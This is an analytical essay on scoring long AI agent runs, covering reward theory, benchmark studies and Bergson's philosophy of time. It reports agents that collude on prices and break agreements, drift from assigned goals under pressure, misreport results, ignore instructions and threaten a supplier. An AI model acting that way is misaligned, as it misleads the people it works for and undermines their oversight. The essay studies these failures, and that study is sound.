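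*VeriGate* (2026) adds that process reward models can be biased or badly calibrated, and that a system in training can learn to exploit their mistakes. A reliable check of the final answer is harder to exploit, but it doesn't show which steps helped. Some developers combine the two. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes a method for coding tasks that rewards good reasoning only if the final program is correct, so the step scores depend on the result of the whole attempt.

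### Which goals satisfy the hypothesis?

Bowling and colleagues prove exactly which conditions a goal must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold. They define a goal as a set of preferences among runs, and among gambles whose outcomes are runs. This definition rules out one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, in which the task requires a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state produce identical runs, so there is no reason to prefer one to the other.

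Four of the conditions come from the standard theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed:

- Completeness: for any two options, the designer prefers one or considers them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, it remains so when a coin flip might replace either of them with the same third option.
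- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Together, these guarantee a numerical score for whole runs whose average matches the designer's preferences. The fifth condition turns that score into a sum of Markov rewards. It requires the score of a run that begins with step $e$ and continues with $h$ to be

$$u(e \text{ followed by } h) = r(e) + \gamma(e)\,u(h),$$

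where the discount $\gamma(e)$ can depend on the step but must lie between 0 and 1. The first step can make everything after it matter less, but it can't reverse which continuation is better.

The goal of matching date formats breaks this condition. Let $a_1$ be the choice of *a* in the first report, $a_2$ the same choice in the second, and so on. The formula gives

$$u(a_1,a_2) - u(a_1,b_2) = \gamma(a_1)\,[u(a_2) - u(b_2)],$$
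$$u(b_1,b_2) - u(b_1,a_2) = \gamma(b_1)\,[u(b_2) - u(a_2)].$$

Both left-hand sides must be positive, since the consistent run should score higher in each case. But the two brackets have opposite signs, so this is impossible.

Abel and colleagues would agree, and they acknowledge that rewards could depend on history. They take the set of states as fixed, while Bowling and colleagues also consider a designer who observes more than the agent does and bases the reward on those observations. Evaluators are usually closer to that designer, because they have a log of the whole run.

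Bowling and colleagues suggest the same fix for some attitudes to risk. Suppose an agent randomly receives zero points or one, then chooses to take either zero or one more. If the designer dislikes variation in the total strongly enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always one. The score for its choice therefore has to depend on the first result.

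A better memory doesn't help when the goal sets a limit on an average. Suppose a company wants its agent to do as many jobs as possible while causing no more than one complaint a day on average. Plan A completes six jobs a day with one complaint, and plan B completes ten with two, so the company prefers A. Now suppose a coin flip each morning decides whether the agent works or stays idle. Plan A then averages three jobs and half a complaint, and plan B averages five jobs and one complaint. Both are within the limit, so the company prefers B. Adding the same coin flip to both plans has reversed the company's preference, which violates independence. No score for single runs can therefore have an average that ranks plans as the company does, even if the score depends on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained goals can fall outside their theorem.

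An evaluator can handle such a goal by keeping two totals and applying the limit separately. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several scores can pick out any set of policies that involve no random choices. For the two reports, one score could give a point for *a* in the first report and subtract one for *a* in the second. Both consistent runs total 0, while $(a,b)$ totals 1 and $(b,a)$ totals −1. If the evaluator requires this total and its negative to be at least 0, only the consistent runs pass, even though no step score uses memory. The evaluator has to apply the test to each run, because an agent that alternated between the two inconsistent runs would also average 0.

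*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward also can't express goals whose parts the designer can't compare or measure on a common scale. For example, a designer may be unable to say whether a just decision is better than a merciful one, yet not consider them equally good. Assigning weights to justice and mercy in a rubric would produce a ranking that the designer didn't hold beforehand.

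## What has been found by reading or judging whole runs?

Reward theory proves that some goals need a score that depends on a run's history, but it doesn't show how often real agents fail in ways that ordinary step scores miss. To find out, researchers have run agents for hundreds or thousands of actions and then read the logs, or have asked experts to judge the finished work.

Reading or judging whole runs has revealed agents that stopped too early, abandoned a simulated business over a misread delivery date, or kept pursuing an old goal after they should have switched to a new one. It has also revealed programs that passed their tests but weren't good enough to use. Many of these failures are easy to count once someone has noticed them, but the count often describes the whole run rather than a single step.

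### Stopping too early

*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2025) presents three environments in which an agent has to discover hidden rules by experiment. In one, it moves around a grid and works out how each of five letters affects its score or energy. In another, it submits pairs of five-letter sequences and infers the five rules that transform them. In the third, it crosses alien organisms with three sets of genes and works out how they inherit traits. In all three, the agent then submits a description of the rules, and another language model awards points for each correct rule.

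The researchers tested five models in two settings. In the fixed setting, the agent had to take 50 steps before submitting its answer, or 25 in the genetics task. In the free setting, it could submit at any time. A step here is one interaction with the environment, so taking notes counts as a tool call but not as a step. The table shows the average number of tool calls per run.

| Model | Sequences, fixed | Sequences, free | Genetics, fixed | Genetics, free |
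|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93 | 22 | 71 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85 | 23 | 69 | 33 |
| GLM-4.5 | 54 | 18 | – | 133 |
| Kimi K2 | 67 | 18 | 54 | 41 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99 | 25 | 66 | 17 |

(The published figure for GLM-4.5 in the fixed genetics task is identical to its figure for the grid, which is probably a copying error, so the table leaves it out.)

When the models could choose when to stop, all of them stopped much sooner on the sequence task, and Qwen3-235B's score there fell by 6.4 points. But on the genetics task, DeepSeek-V3 made a sixth as many tool calls with this freedom and scored slightly higher. Gemini gained about four points on both the grid and the genetics task. Luo and colleagues suggest that the fixed limit had given it too little room to explore, but this is hard to reconcile with Gemini making fewer tool calls without the limit.

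Longer runs didn't reliably help either. When the researchers gave GLM-4.5 budgets of 25 to 150 steps, it scored highest on the grid with 125 steps and highest in the genetics task with 25. We therefore can't tell from the number of steps whether an agent stopped too early, because that depends on what it could still have learned and used.

Scoring each action separately would probably have missed the problem. Submitting an answer is a valid action, so a grader would have to compare all the evidence gathered so far with the evidence the rules require to mark it as premature. Stopping early can even improve an agent's average step score, as Fan and colleagues saw with a small model that abandoned hard tasks.

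Luo and colleagues also conclude that the length of the task limits agents more than the difficulty of any single rule does. When they increased the number of hidden rules in the grid from one to five, GLM-4.5's share of the available points fell from 34.4% to 5.6%. But each extra rule adds 20 points to the total available. In points, the agent scored 6.9 with one rule and 5.6 with two, three, four or five. It made more tool calls when there were more rules, but learned almost the same amount. Failing to learn more when there are more rules is a real weakness, but it is not the steady decline suggested by the percentages.

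### A business that stops selling

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had each agent run a simulated vending machine business. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers with a search engine, orders stock by email and instructs a second agent, which fills the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. None of these jobs is difficult. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, which usually takes about 25 million tokens, and ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The main score is the agent's net worth at the end, counting cash and unsold stock.

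Each model had five runs, and one person did the task once for comparison.

| | Average net worth | Net worth in worst run | Average days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human | $844 | $844 | Still selling at day 67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more than twice as much as the person on average, but in its worst run it sold nothing. The logs show that runs usually failed over the same small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived. It told the second agent to stock the machine and got an error, because the delivery came later in the day. The agent could have solved the problem by waiting a few hours.

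Agents strayed from the task for long stretches. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that it was closing the business, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods came, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It emailed the supplier every day with threats of legal action, first giving 30 days' notice and eventually one second. In another run, o3-mini wrote that it would move on to the next day but didn't call the tool to do it, and made no working tool call for about 1,300 messages.

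Step scores would have detected some of these failures. A simple check for a valid tool call in each message would have exposed o3-mini's failure. Haiku's emails would have passed that check, and a grader who read only one email couldn't have known that the goods had arrived. Waiting for the next day is even harder to score, because it is the right action when the machine is full and the wrong one when it has been empty for a week. A grader would need to know the state of the machine, but not the whole history of the run.

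The number of days until sales stop depends on the whole run, because a pause in sales counts as the end only if no sales follow. After 245 messages, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it worked out from the date of an old email that it had tried to stock its goods before they arrived, and it began selling again. An evaluator who called the run a failure at message 245, or at message 1,000, would have been wrong.

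Backlund and Petersson also tested whether agents lost track simply because their context had filled up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its context was full, and across nine models the date the context filled up was only weakly correlated with the date sales stopped (0.17). The evidence is weak because it compares averages from a few runs of each model, but it suggests that a full context was not the only cause.

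Later versions of the test are harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each run now covers a full simulated year, with dishonest suppliers, late or missing deliveries and customers who want refunds. The only headline score is the agent's year-end bank balance. Andon Labs, which runs the test, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

In 2026 the company also had three models run competing machines and email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, and that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) adds that Opus broke 11 agreements, far more than its rivals. Both are short trade-press accounts. Cutting a price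 is permitted, and it breaks an agreement only because of an earlier email. As with the two date formats, a scorer has to know the earlier choice to judge the later one. The bank balance can't be used to detect broken agreements, because breaking them may have raised it.

### Drift from an assigned goal

An agent can also carry out each action competently while moving away from its assigned goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with a simulated investment fund. The agent's goal, set in its system prompt (the standing instructions given at the start), was either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each time step was one quarter of trading. The agent then received news articles and emails from colleagues and investors in favour of the other goal, but never an order to change.

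The researchers compared each run with a baseline run that had no such pressure. Let $\phi$ be the share of the available money that the agent invested in stocks that fitted its assigned goal. Drift through action is

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{test}},$$

or zero if the difference is negative. An agent that put 80% of its money into the right stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure has a drift of 0.2.

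After 30 quarters, four models from 2024 had drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 when their goal was profit and by 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent to completely ignore the other goal greatly reduced the drift.

In a harder version, Arike and colleagues prompted the agent to pursue profit for a while as a means to reducing emissions, then switch to low-emission stocks and sell the others. They measured a second kind of drift here, "drift through inaction", which is the extra share of the final portfolio still in stocks that the agent should have sold. It was consistently larger than drift through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right stocks after the switch, but the longer it had pursued profit before it, the more of the old stocks it kept.

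An evaluator who scored each purchase would have given Haiku nearly full marks, because its failure was a sale it never made, which left no wrong step in the log. The failure is still easy to detect by checking what the portfolio holds after each quarter.

Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. Filling the context with one repeated word produced little drift, so length alone didn't explain it. Replacing the agent's earlier responses with nonsense produced more drift, and the models most prone to drift seemed to be affected most. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their past behaviour, much as in self-conditioning, although most of the correlations were too weak to be statistically significant.

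*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. But several continued to drift when they took over a run in which the older GPT-4o mini had already drifted. A test that started every agent with a clean log would have missed this weakness. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

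The follow-up also changed the measure. Menon and colleagues score the portfolio as it stands at time $t$:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{A_t - M_t}{B_t}\right),$$

where $A_t$ is the money in stocks that fit the goal, $M_t$ is the money in stocks that go against it, and $B_t$ is the total. If the agent has invested everything, this is just the share of its money in the wrong stocks.

The two measures can give different results for the same run. Suppose an agent receives $10 million a quarter and share prices don't change. It buys the wrong stocks for five quarters, then sells them all and buys only the right ones for another five. It has invested $150 million, because the $50 million from the sale is counted twice, and $100 million of that went into the right stocks. If the baseline agent made no mistakes, the 2025 measure of drift through action gives one third and the 2026 measure gives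 zero. The 2025 measure is better for an investor who cares about the first five quarters, and the 2026 measure is better for one who only wants to know whether the agent has recovered.

Neither number shows why the agent missed its goal. GPT-5-mini drifted under one version of the prompt but not under another with an explicit instruction to use the whole budget, including stocks it already held. Some of its drift therefore came from a reasonable reading of an unclear instruction. In a second environment, Menon and colleagues told agents to put insured patients first in a hospital emergency queue, while messages urged them to put the sickest first. The researchers measured drift as the share of patient pairs in the wrong order. Models that took over an already drifted run returned to their instructions more reliably than in the trading test. But when they had to switch goals partway through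 their own run, many drifted more than in trading. Many people would consider drift towards treating the sickest first an improvement.

### Code that passes its tests

Expert judgement of finished work can show that the test of success was incomplete. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. The projects' maintainers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent's code passed all the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 runs by hand and judged that none had produced code a project could accept without substantial extra work.

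| Problem found by reviewers | Runs that failed the tests (11) | Runs that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or inadequate | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from failures in the main function, problems were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed, so passing the tests was a poor guide to the rest of the code's quality. The reviewers estimated that code that passed would still need 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time a maintainer had taken to do the whole task. These estimates are rough, the reviewers hadn't written the original code, and both projects have unusually high standards. The person who shared METR's results on the LessWrong forum advised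 readers not to take the absolute numbers too seriously.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) followed this up with maintainers, the people who decide which code changes a project accepts. Maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes) that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. According to LeadDev, a news site for software engineers, they would have rejected between half and two-thirds of them, depending on the model.

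This result is less extreme than none out of four, but the two are compatible. If maintainers would accept a third of the code that passes its tests, four rejections in a row would happen about 20% of the time.

METR warns against reading too much into the follow-up. The models had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and better instructions might fix many of the faults. METR still considers benchmarks useful evidence.

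The comparison shows that passing the tests was too weak a standard. A program can still measure some of the missing qualities, such as formatting and which parts of the code have no tests. Judging whether a colleague will be able to maintain the code in two years is much harder to automate.

### Two research projects that ran smoothly

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research instead of programming tasks. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given unfamiliar data. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a paper on each question. The original authors then reviewed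 the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. They also caught subordinate agents misreporting results five times. Humans only fixed a bug in the surrounding software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing.

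The failures lay in how the agents directed the work. One planned to spend 42 hours exploring different methods but settled on one after five hours. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, based on small experiments, and never went back to look for a better one, although it had more than 100 hours left. Both had access to AI reviewers, which repeatedly found serious weaknesses. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. David Africa, who reviewed one of the papers, wrote that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

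Such a run could earn good step scores. Withdrawing a claim that the evidence doesn't support makes a paper more accurate, so a grader would be right to approve each revision. After many such revisions, though, the paper had little left to contribute. The agent should have started again at some point, but it was not clear after which revision.

Some other failures were much simpler. The agents increasingly ignored explicit instructions as the runs went on, and both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which a short program could have checked.

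Two rejections are too few to estimate how often such agents fail. An agent with an even chance of acceptance would have both papers rejected a quarter of the time. The evidence is mostly in the content of the reviews, but the reviewers knew that an AI had produced the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and saw most of the same failures, but they couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time. Their findings fit METR's November update, in which models did worse on tasks that needed judgement.

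The study's participants agreed more about what the agents did than about why they did it. Explaining why the agents failed takes more than a list of their actions. Some participants attributed the failures to a lack of creativity, others to poor reasoning or an early commitment that the agents couldn't give up.

### Can these failures be measured once someone has named them?

A defender of metrics can reply that every failure described here could be quantified, and most already are. The trading studies scored drift from 0 to 1. Vending-Bench records when sales stop, and anyone with the log can count the messages that passed without a working tool call. A program could count repeated loops by comparing each email with the previous ones. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test in which agents run vending machines at several sites, notes that final results reveal little about why agents fail, and lists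 evaluations that now measure progress or trace gains and losses to particular actions.

This reply is largely right, but many of these measures depend on more than the current action, so they are not step scores in the usual sense. The drift scores use the agent's holdings as well as its latest purchase, counting broken agreements requires a record of earlier emails, and the date of the last sale is certain only when the run is over. These measures are evidence that long-run behaviour can be measured, but not that scoring each action is enough.

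A count can also miss other forms of the fault it was designed to detect. In the first two research projects, the agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. An evaluator might have started counting unspent money as a sign that agents give up too easily. GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored very well on that measure, even though it also budgeted poorly. It spent everything in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left almost nothing for testing the best one properly or writing the paper.

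It is also hard to know in advance which failures to measure. Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 collaborators for predictions. Of the 11 who answered the question about failures, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, which didn't happen. Both runs would have scored very well on a metric designed around that prediction.

### How far can we trust the judges?

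When no formula exists, an evaluator can still ask a person or a model for a score, but this is expensive. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers because the reviewing took days and required experts on the exact research question. An evaluator could run thousands of automatic tests for the same money.

Expert judges also disagree. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and each would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. If each had chosen a quarter at random, they would have disagreed on about 38%, so the reviews contained some information, but not much. Their agreement corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.33, well below the 0.79 between people and the model that checked single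 rubric items in Odysseys.

Using more judges can reduce some of this noise. About half of the variation in NeurIPS review scores was subjective. If that applies to each reviewer and their errors are independent, averaging four reviewers' scores reduces the subjective part to about a fifth of the variation in the average score.

Model judges are cheaper, but they can understate serious faults. The AI reviewers in the research projects found many of the faults that the human experts found, but listed the worst ones alongside minor complaints and mostly recommended a weak rejection for papers that the experts rejected outright. One reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts that the others criticised heavily, and the agents gave its verdict too much weight. Since both papers were bad, it's unclear from this study whether the stricter reviewers would have recognised a good one.

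### Unmeasured or unmeasurable?

Every failure these studies found could be detected by some measurement. Code formatting and paper length were not part of the score, but both are trivial to check. Drift and broken agreements are harder to detect, because the scorer needs information from outside the current step. The value of a research paper is harder still to measure, because the only available instrument is a panel of experts who partly disagree, but their judgments still provide a noisy measurement.

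Two judges could agree on every detail of the hospital queue and still disagree about whether moving the sickest patient to the front was a failure, because they have different standards for what the agent ought to do. Any score for that run has to adopt one of those standards. Averaging more opinions wouldn't settle the disagreement, and neither would a more detailed log or a different unit of measurement.

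In practice, someone also has to notice a failure before anyone can count it. In the first version of Vending-Bench, the useful count was the number of days until sales stopped. In the 2026 competition, it was the number of broken agreements, which no one had reason to count when each agent ran the only machine.

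## Is activity continuous in a way that measured units must miss?

Once someone has noticed a failure in a long run, evaluators can usually find a way to measure it. A more radical objection is that activity is continuous, and any measurement that divides it into units loses what made it an activity. The best-known version comes from the French philosopher Henri Bergson (1859–1941). He wrote about consciousness, movement and evolution, so applying his argument to AI agents goes beyond anything he claimed.

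### Counting and the melody

Bergson's argument in *Time and Free Will* (1889) starts from counting. A shepherd can tell his fifty sheep apart, but to count them he has to ignore their differences. The units must also stay separate, and the earlier ones must remain while we add the later ones. Past moments don't remain, so Bergson concludes that when we count moments, we are counting marks that we have set side by side in an imagined space.

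Bergson gives the example of a listener hearing a distant bell. The listener can let the strokes combine into a rhythm without counting them. To count them, he has to strip the sounds of their qualities and line them up as identical marks. The notes of a melody also come one after another, yet we hear each of them in the others. If a musician holds one note too long, we notice because the whole phrase changes, not because we measure the note's length. Bergson calls this kind of succession "duration". Its moments run into each other, and he thinks that dividing it into equal units replaces it with a row of marks.

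Bergson gives another example. While he was writing, a nearby clock struck several times before he noticed. He worked out the number by imagining one stroke, then two, then three, until at four the total effect matched what he remembered. He had heard all four strokes without counting them. Nobody could reconstruct that experience from the number alone, but he could still work out the number from the experience, so the example is less one-sided than he seems to have intended.

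### The film and the arrow

In *Creative Evolution* (1907), Bergson extends the argument from consciousness to change in general. He compares ordinary thought to a film of a marching regiment. Each photograph is still, and the movement comes from the projector, which moves every film in the same way. When we think about a change, we likewise take a few still views of it and join them with a vague idea of "becoming". Adding more photographs doesn't supply the movement, because each new one is just another still image between two others.

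He uses this to answer Zeno, the ancient Greek philosopher who argued that motion is impossible. Zeno said that a flying arrow is at one place at each moment, so it is at rest at each moment and never moves. Bergson replies that the arrow is never *at* a point on its path. It passes through the point and could stop there, but then there would be two flights instead of one, so we can't divide the flight the way we can divide the line the arrow has travelled.

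In another of Zeno's puzzles, Achilles chases a tortoise that has a head start. Each time he reaches the place where the tortoise was, it has moved on, so it seems he can never catch it. Bergson answers that Achilles runs in steps, each a single act, rather than in these stages, and that after enough steps he has passed the tortoise.

Bergson allows that a movement can be a series of indivisible acts rather than one unbroken whole, and he asks us to "respect the natural articulations". He objects to divisions that an observer imposes from outside. He grants that snapshots are the right tool when we only want to act, but he thinks it is a mistake to treat them as an account of what change is.

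### Russell on number and motion

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell attacked these ideas in a 1912 paper. The paper forms the main part of *The Philosophy of Bergson* (Russell and Carr, 1914), which also contains a reply by H. Wildon Carr and Russell's response to Carr.

Russell argues that Bergson's theory of counting confuses a number with a collection that has that number of members. The twelve apostles and the twelve months are both collections of twelve, but neither is the number 12. We may need space to picture twelve dots, but that doesn't mean we need it to understand the number. Russell suspects that Bergson thought in visual images and mistook this habit for a necessity of all thought.

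A program that counts an agent's tool calls seems to support Russell. It adds one to a stored total after each call and doesn't need to keep the calls themselves. Bergson could answer that the stored total is itself a mark in space. But that would show only that a count needs a lasting record, which is no reason to think the record misses anything important.

On motion, Russell accepts that the arrow is at exactly one place at each instant. He thinks that Zeno and Bergson share a mistaken assumption, namely that a moving arrow must be in some special state of motion at every instant. For Russell, motion is just being at different places at different times, and at intermediate places in between. Speed at an instant fits this account, because its definition refers to positions at other times:

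$$v(t) = \lim_{h \to 0} \frac{x(t+h) - x(t)}{h}.$$

An ordinary film leaves gaps because there is nothing between one picture and the next. Russell therefore imagines a film with infinitely many pictures, in which there is another picture between any two. He says this film would represent continuous motion perfectly.

Bergson had already rejected this kind of reply. He wrote that it is absurd to suppose that movement is made of immobilities, however many still views we take. Russell answered that a whole need not consist of smaller versions of itself. A friendship is made of people who are friends, not of smaller friendships, and a motion likewise need not be made of motions. I think Russell is right, and that an agent's run can succeed even though no step in it is a smaller success of the same kind.

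The two accounts give the same answer about Achilles. Suppose he runs at ten metres a second and the tortoise, which starts 90 metres ahead, crawls at one. Zeno's stages take 9 seconds, 0.9 seconds, 0.09 seconds and so on, which add up to

$$9 + 0.9 + 0.09 + \cdots = 10 \text{ seconds}.$$

If Achilles takes two-metre steps, he draws level at the end of his fiftieth step, also after ten seconds. Bergson does not object to mathematics that only works out positions. He and Russell disagree about whether anything remains to be explained once we know all the positions. No measurement could settle that, because both expect the same measurements.

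According to *Russell Reads Bergson* (Vrahimis, 2019), later scholars have questioned basic parts of Russell's reading, including his claim that Bergson was hostile to the intellect. Russell came to think that his paper on Bergson was too flippant. In *Henri Bergson and the Theory of Relativity*, Kuszmiruk (2025) argues that Bergson's critique of time in physics remains relevant, although she finds a significant error in his treatment of time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks.

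Russell raised a more serious objection in a 1911 letter that Vrahimis quotes. He understood Bergson to hold that the raw material of experience is a continuous flux to which no concept exactly applies, and he suggested that this flux was itself a philosopher's construction. If so, someone who complains that units miss the continuity of an activity is comparing one description with another, not with the activity itself.

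### Rhythms and practical concepts

In *The Dialectic of Duration* (1936), the French philosopher of science Gaston Bachelard accepted much of Bergson's psychology but denied that duration is continuous. He argued that duration is built from discontinuous rhythms and that we construct the continuity we feel. On his account, a melody sounds continuous because we recognise its rhythm and returning themes, and we have to learn to hear it that way.

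An AI agent resembles Bachelard's picture more than Bergson's. The software running the agent calls the model again for each action and supplies the record of the run so far. The model usually keeps no memory between calls, so it can build on earlier actions only because it receives this record.

If duration consists of rhythms, measurements taken at the wrong interval can still miss them. Suppose an agent alternates between editing a file and running the tests. An evaluator who looks at every second action will see only edits or only tests, and one who sees only edits may conclude that the agent never checks its work. Looking at every action fixes this, so the evaluator doesn't have to give up counting.

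In *On Bergson's metaphysics of time*, the German philosopher Max Horkheimer (1934) agrees with Bergson that the concepts of science come from practical work. Dividing time into instants helps people predict and repeat results. But Horkheimer thinks Bergson is wrong to exclude these concepts from philosophical truth and confine them to the science of dead objects. Early Greek philosophers treated water and air as the ultimate nature of things. People gave up that belief, but the concepts remained just as useful. Similarly, an evaluator can stop believing that a run is nothing more than its steps and still use step scores where they help.

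Horkheimer also accuses Bergson of exempting his own metaphysics from history. Bergson traces scientific concepts to practical needs but treats his own intuition as direct access to the truth. Horkheimer adds that turning time into an eternal principle in effect denies time. A grader who reads a whole run may make a similar mistake by assuming that step scores reflect somebody's practical interests but an overall impression does not.

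Bergson and Horkheimer also disagree about possibility. In a later essay that Horkheimer discusses, Bergson says that we call an event possible only by projecting it into the past after it has happened. Horkheimer objects that forces and tendencies exist before anything realises them. The chance that an agent will complete a half-finished run is a tendency of this kind. Evaluators can estimate it by restarting the run many times from the same point, which is impossible with a life or a period of history.

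### What does a record of an agent leave out?

Bergson's argument combines the claims that measurement omits something, that it distorts what it records, and that the omission matters for the purpose at hand. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A bus timetable omits the view from the window, but its arrival times can still be correct, and the omission matters to a tourist but not to a commuter.

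Every record of an agent omits something, but continuity has little to do with it. A language model picks its tokens from a fixed list, and there is no further token between one token and the next. Unlike a continuous length, which can be halved forever, a run of 1,000 tokens can be halved only about ten times before reaching single tokens. The voltages in the computer's chips vary continuously, but engineers design the chips so that small variations don't change the result.

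A defender of Bergson could reply that the strokes of a bell and the notes of a tune are also separate events, and that the continuity in his examples is in the listener's experience. That is fair, but it makes the argument harder to apply to agents. According to *Time and Free Will*, duration exists only for a conscious being, and a pendulum that nobody observes has only its present position. An agent that isn't conscious would therefore have no duration for an evaluator to miss. If an agent is conscious, step scores leave out its experience, but nobody designed them to measure that.

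*Creative Evolution* attributes duration to reality as a whole, including machines. On that view, the objection that measured units miss continuous activity applies to every measurement, including the pass-or-fail score for a finished task, so it gives no special reason to distrust scores for single steps.

Continuity matters more in the agent's surroundings. An agent that uses a website through screenshots sees only snapshots of a page that keeps changing. If an error message appears for two seconds between screenshots taken five seconds apart, the agent will miss it, and so will an evaluator who has only the screenshots. One screenshot a second would catch it. A finite number of snapshots is therefore enough to detect the message, whereas Bergson says that no number can reconstruct a change.

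His comparison with film does identify a gap in the record. The movement on the screen comes from the projector rather than the frames, and an agent's actions likewise come from a model that the log doesn't contain. The log doesn't show what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Two agents may leave identical logs of a run in which every tool call worked, even if only one could have recovered from a failed call. An evaluator can find out which one by making a call fail on purpose, without any theory of continuous time.

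### Does measurement change the run?

One worry about Zhao's proposed experiment is that an agent may work differently on a shortened task. Bergson's remark about the arrow supports this worry, since an arrow that stops halfway makes a different flight.

An evaluator can copy an agent's files and context partway through a run without telling the agent, and the original run will continue as it would have anyway. If the copy is complete enough and the evaluator restores the same surroundings, the same model with the same settings can continue from the copy with the same chances of taking each next action.

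Other measurements do interfere with the agent's behaviour. When Li and colleagues asked agents to state their confidence at every step, the answers could become part of what the agents read later. Evaluators can check for this effect by comparing runs with and without the question.

A score can also distort a run by treating unlike steps as the same. In the revenue example, the 9/10 score for calls gives equal credit for listing the folder and for opening the out-of-date price list. The full log identifies each step, so an evaluator who keeps it can undo the distortion.

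A division that ignores how the agent works may be harder to correct. Ord's original half-life model spreads the risk of failure evenly over the time a human would take, so it treats a task like the uniform line in Zeno's puzzle, which can be cut anywhere. In practice, most of the risk may lie in one decision. Bergson would have good reason to object to this division, and so would a statistician who found that the risk varied. Neither objection rules out dividing the task by the agent's own calls or decisions.

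### Which omissions matter?

Bergson accepts snapshots for practical purposes, which weakens his argument as an objection to evaluation. A company that uses step scores to choose between agents or to decide when to stop a run is using them for a practical purpose. He could still object if the company treated the scores as a complete account of the run.

To find out whether an omission matters, we have to say what the evaluator wants to know. Let $Y$ be that fact, $S$ the step scores and $H$ the information they leave out. The omission is harmless if

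$$P(Y \mid S, H) = P(Y \mid S),$$

meaning that someone who already has the scores would learn nothing more about $Y$ from the rest of the run.

In the example of the two date formats, suppose each date scores one point if it is in either format, and the agent picks each date's format independently and at random. Every run then scores (1, 1). These scores are enough to show whether each date is in a permitted format. If the evaluator instead wants to know whether the two formats match, the scores leave a 50% chance that they do, and the evaluator needs the full record to find out. Whether it is harmless or serious to leave out the formats therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to know, not on whether writing a report is a continuous activity.

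### The past without continuity

The most useful part of Bergson's view is that each moment carries its past. In a passage from *Creative Evolution* that Protevi, in *Creative Evolution Chapter 1*, quotes, duration is "the continuous progress of the past which gnaws into the future". For an agent, we can keep the dependence on the past and drop the continuity. If $o_t$ is what the agent observes before action $a_t$, the chance of each action is

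$$P(a_t \mid o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

An agent's actions and observations are separate items, but each action may depend on everything that came before it. This dependence is enough to explain why a step can look different in isolation and why the error rate can change after earlier errors. Whether a step also depends on the purpose it serves is a question about intention, which a continuous view of time wouldn't answer.

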